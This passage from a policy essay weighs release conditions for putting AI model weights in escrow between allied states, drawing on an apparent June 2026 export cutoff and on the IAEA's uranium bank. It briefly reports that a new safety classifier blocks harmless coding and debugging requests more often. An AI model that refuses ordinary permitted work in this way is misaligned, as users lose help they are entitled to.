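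The treaty should contain the only list of release conditions, and the other documents should refer to it without restating it. The export licence needs particular care because officials who took no part in the negotiations may issue it on a standard form. If that form routinely requires new approval before any transfer, it in effect adds a release condition that the recipient never accepted.

The two states, the developer and the agent should also agree to use the same tribunal. If the developer could sue the agent in California while the states arbitrated in The Hague, the arbitrators might have to wait for the Californian court, much as the Boston arbitration had to wait for the judge in Seattle.

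### Fix the right before the crisis

When it signs, the developer should grant the recipient a licence that can be used only after release. Logitech had only been promised a licence and lost, while the German company that won its source code in 2005 already held a conditional transfer.

The supplier state should issue an export authorisation when the weights are deposited, and it should cover the later handover, so that the recipient doesn't have to apply in the middle of a crisis. The supplier could still revoke the authorisation, but that would be a deliberate breach of the treaty, whereas a government that has promised only to consider an application can leave it unanswered.

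### Say what "access" includes

FilmFlex and Piksel also disagreed about whether "access" to source code meant getting a copy. An agreement about weights has to define both the access to a service whose loss triggers release and the access to the weights that the recipient then gets.

The definition of the service should name the users whose access counts. The Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 on 26 June, but only for selected American organisations. If the contract had referred only to the service being "unavailable", the developer could have argued that the outage ended that day, even though no foreign customer had regained access.

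The definition should also name the model. Anthropic's older models kept working throughout June, so a recipient that had lost Fable 5 would have had no claim under a clause covering loss of access to "the developer's AI services".

Quality is harder to define. Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, and Anthropic acknowledges that it blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This change was modest, but a supplier could restore a much worse model under the same name. Leicht, in an essay on how countries should import AI, describes exporters that sell foreigners a weaker version or divert scarce computing power to their own users. He warns that exporters can always feign constraints that fall outside the contract. The parties could therefore agree on a minimum daily volume and a minimum score on a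 fixed set of test tasks, and count any day the service misses either minimum as a lost day.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for allies to share a jointly trained model. Their users could query it directly over the internet, or a licensed organisation in each country could receive the model and run it for users there. A state that wants to receive the model itself on release should list everything it needs to run it, including the full-precision weights, the software and settings, the instructions and the current safety classifiers. A similarly broad definition helped FilmFlex win its argument over access.

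### Do not let a brief cure restart the count

A supplier state could restore a model for one weekend just before the deadline, like a software vendor that repairs the same fault on day 29 of every cure period.

Counting lost days over a longer period prevents this, much as ICANN counts faulty deposits over 30 days. Under a limit of 14 lost days in any 90, a supplier that restored service for a weekend would delay release by only those two days, because the count would stop rising but would not return to zero.

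### Keep the deposit current and test it

Piksel had to update its deposit after every material change to the code and at least once every three months, according to the High Court's judgment. A duty to update only every quarter would have been useless in June, because Fable 5 was on offer for only three days before the cutoff. The escrow would probably have held an older model, perhaps one that the recipient could still use online. The developer should have to deposit each model before first offering it to the recipient's users. It should also have to deposit later changes to the safeguards, or the recipient might receive the weights with a flawed classifier that the developer had already fixed.

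Iron Mountain found that half the software deposits it analysed needed major help from the developer, which is a good reason to test weights too. The escrow agent could load them on a clean system, run a few hundred test tasks and compare the answers with those of the live service. Testing requires expensive chips, and every test exposes the weights to more people and machines. A sensible compromise would be to test each new model once, in a sealed facility, and afterwards check only that the file's digital fingerprint has not changed.

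### Four triggers and the June cutoff

The table applies four possible triggers to the cutoff of 12 June to 1 July 2026. It assumes that the escrow held the current weights and that the agent could deliver them at once. It also assumes, generously, that the US government had authorised the release in advance and did not revoke its permission.

| Trigger | When it fires | Effect on the recipient state | Effect on the supplier state |
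|---|---|---|---|
| The developer becomes insolvent | Never | 19 days without the model | None |
| The supplier's government imposes any restriction | 12 June | Weights on the first day | Permanent loss of control over a three-day-old model |
| 14 consecutive days without access | 26 June | Weights five days before the service returns | The same permanent loss |
| 14 consecutive days without access, then a 30-day cure period | Does not fire | 19 days without the model | None |

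The insolvency trigger would have been worthless. Wingrove and Metz put Anthropic's latest valuation at more than $900 billion, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A recipient that had copied this trigger from a standard software escrow would have paid for an escrow that did not cover the most likely kind of loss.

A trigger that fires on any government restriction protects the recipient best but could do the supplier enormous harm. Under such a trigger, the United States would have lost control of the weights on the first evening because of a suspected flaw in the model's safeguards. Within about two and a half weeks, Anthropic had a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The released copies would have had this classifier only if their holders chose to install it. If 20 allies had signed the same agreement,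 there would have been 20 such copies. The trigger would also release the weights when a government recalled a model that really was dangerous, which might discourage such recalls.

The 14-day trigger would have fired at 5.21 p.m. on 26 June, the day the Commerce Department began to relax the order. The recipient would have gained five days' use of the model, and the supplier would have permanently lost control of it. That would have been a very poor exchange, although nobody could have known on 26 June that the service was about to return.

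Even this result depends on how fast the agent works. The Iron Mountain form gives the agent five business days to notify the vendor, and Fable 5 came back on the third. So the agreement has to specify whether the recipient keeps its right to the weights if the service returns before the agent delivers them. It probably should not keep that right, since it has its service back and a release cannot be undone.

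If American officials had known that they would lose control of the weights on 26 June, the deadline might have led them to restore access for allies first rather than last. This is speculation, but escrow companies report that the threat of release often gets software repaired.

Adding the 30-day cure period would have prevented the release, because access returned on the fifth day of that period. That was probably the best of the four results for this cutoff, since a 19-day interruption hardly justifies a permanent transfer. But if the cutoff had continued, the recipient would have waited until 26 July, by then 44 days without the model. Leading American models are thought to be six to nine months ahead, and 44 days is between a sixth and a quarter of that lead. And because the trigger requires consecutive days, the supplier could have avoided it indefinitely by restoring access for a day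 every few weeks.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

States have already created a reserve of nuclear fuel with written release conditions. The IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of fuel for most power reactors, at a metal plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. This is enough to power a large city for three years. The reserve gives countries more confidence that they can rely on foreign fuel without building enrichment plants, which can also produce material for weapons.

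A country can buy from the bank if it meets all the criteria listed by the IAEA:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant.
- The country cannot get the uranium on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest inspection report concluded that the country had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The IAEA's Board of Governors is not considering any problem with inspections there.
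- The country has a comprehensive inspection agreement that will cover the uranium.

The country must also sign a supply agreement and pay the full cost of refilling the bank. The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed.

It is much better for a named official to decide by published criteria than for the supplier to decide, but not every state will trust that official. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the American nonprofit that offered the first $50 million for the bank, calls the IAEA's Director General a neutral third party but concedes that countries the agency has criticised, such as Iran, may disagree. The IAEA's Board has 35 member states, so other governments can also affect who is eligible. No comparable body exists for AI, so the parties to a weights escrow would have to appoint a decision-maker themselves.

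The bank's most useful lesson for weights is that the supplier's consent to release should be obtained when the supplier makes the deposit. Rauf (2015) recounts that some supplier states wanted the IAEA to ask their permission before passing their uranium on. The agency's staff objected that a reserve subject to such vetoes could not credibly assure supply, and Rauf urged the agency to buy only from sellers who would give up the right. Russia had already given it up for a separate reserve on its own territory. Unlike most software escrow agents, the IAEA also owns what it holds, so no seller can ask for the uranium back.

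No country has yet tested the bank's conditions. The bank opened in December 2019, and the plant's operator told Kazakh media that no country had asked for any uranium by August 2024 (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, 2024). The simplest explanation is that the ordinary market works well. Rauf notes that the market supplies more than 380 reactor reloads a year, while the bank holds enough for about three. The bank took 13 years to go from NTI's offer to a full stock, which would be far too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

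Uranium is much easier to hold in escrow than weights. It can be stored for many years, a reactor uses it up, and inspectors can count the cylinders. The standard supply agreement limits the fuel to use in the power plant that ran short and forbids any military use. A recipient of weights could make the same promises, but the supplier would have no reliable way to check whether it kept them.

Copying the requirement that a country have no other source would also cause trouble, because the supplier could call a free open-weight model a substitute. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a British and American government assessment of one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The supplier could say that Kimi K3 was good enough to practise defence with,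 and the recipient could answer that it completed barely half the attack. An agreement with this requirement needs to name a test and the score a model must reach to count as a substitute.

### Wrongful releases and missed ones

If an escrow agent releases weights by mistake, nobody can take them back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that the developer can no longer update the released copy's safeguards or investigate its abuse, and may never learn that the holder has passed it on. The supplier therefore has good reason to demand stricter proof before release than software contracts require.

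A strict standard of proof can make the guarantee worthless. A recipient that had to prove a cutoff was permanent could almost never succeed, because the supplier could always say that talks were continuing.

It helps to separate whether the service works, which the recipient can prove quickly, from whether a cutoff will last, which nobody can prove in advance. An independent body could check the service by querying the model every few minutes from accounts in the recipient state, much as ICANN monitors internet registries. The agreement could set a very high standard for this evidence without weakening the guarantee. The only practical way to test whether a cutoff will last is to wait.

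Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten cutoffs. Three end within 14 days, five end between 14 and 30 days, and two last a year. A trigger that fires after 14 days releases the weights seven times, and five of those releases are unnecessary. A trigger that fires after 44 days releases them only in the two long cutoffs. The supplier avoids five unnecessary releases that it could not reverse. The recipient waits an extra 30 days in each long cutoff, and also bears any harm from going without the model in the five shorter ones. For office work or research, the later trigger is clearly better. It may not be if the recipient is using the model to defend its hospitals against an attack already under way. A single cutoff, in June 2026, is not enough data to replace the invented numbers with real ones.

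The parties could reduce this conflict by releasing the model in two stages:

"If the named users go without the developer's service for 14 days in any 180-day period, the agent shall run the deposited model for them until the service returns. If they go without the developer's service for 45 days in any 180-day period, the agent shall deliver the weights. Neither duty depends on the reason for the loss of service or on any further consent."

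From 26 June to 1 July, the agent would have run the model for the recipient but kept the weights. The count of lost days would then have stood at 19, so another 26 by early December would have released the weights. While running the model, the agent could have monitored use, kept the safeguards in place and cut off anyone who abused the model. The Common Application's escrow separated object code from source code in a similar way.

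This arrangement would be expensive, because the agent would need a secure data centre with enough chips available at short notice. It would also be subject to export controls. The June order covered any use by foreigners, so the advance authorisation would have to cover the agent's service as well as the weights.

Both sides could back their promises with money. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States might reassure rivals by placing assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke a commitment not to exploit a decisive lead in AI. In a weights escrow, the supplier could forfeit a deposit if it blocked a release that was due, and the recipient could forfeit one if it made a false claim or let the weights leak. The supplier's deposit would at least help the recipient pay for chips or another model. But as *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges, even a large sum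 may not outweigh what a determined state could gain by breaking its word, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

### Whether suppliers would deposit anything

A generous release condition is useless if the supplier refuses to make a deposit because of it. Raymond observes that software vendors increasingly have to accept escrow or lose the sale. The United States is under much less pressure, and a government that would not give the EU even an informal guarantee of service is very unlikely to agree that a one-day interruption should release the weights.

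A supplier might consider a condition that only a long cutoff could meet. Leicht compares a complete cutoff to a nuclear option, because it would destroy the exporting country's credibility and the viability of its AI companies for a long time. A supplier that never intends to go that far gives up less by agreeing to release the weights after 45 days of lost access than after one. It would still have to accept the risk that somebody steals the deposited copy, however narrow the condition.

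The supplier would probably also insist on a security exception, which the agreement could limit to one nonrenewable hold of up to 30 days. A 30-day hold would have covered the entire June cutoff and given Anthropic time to fix the reported fault.

The recipient would have to offer something in return. Uranium producers were paid for what they sold to the bank, whereas a developer that deposits its weights takes on a new risk and earns nothing. The data-centre deals that Leicht proposes could include an escrow. A cautious supplier might offer to deposit only its previous generation of models. That would be much safer for the supplier, but the recipient could probably download something nearly as good for free.
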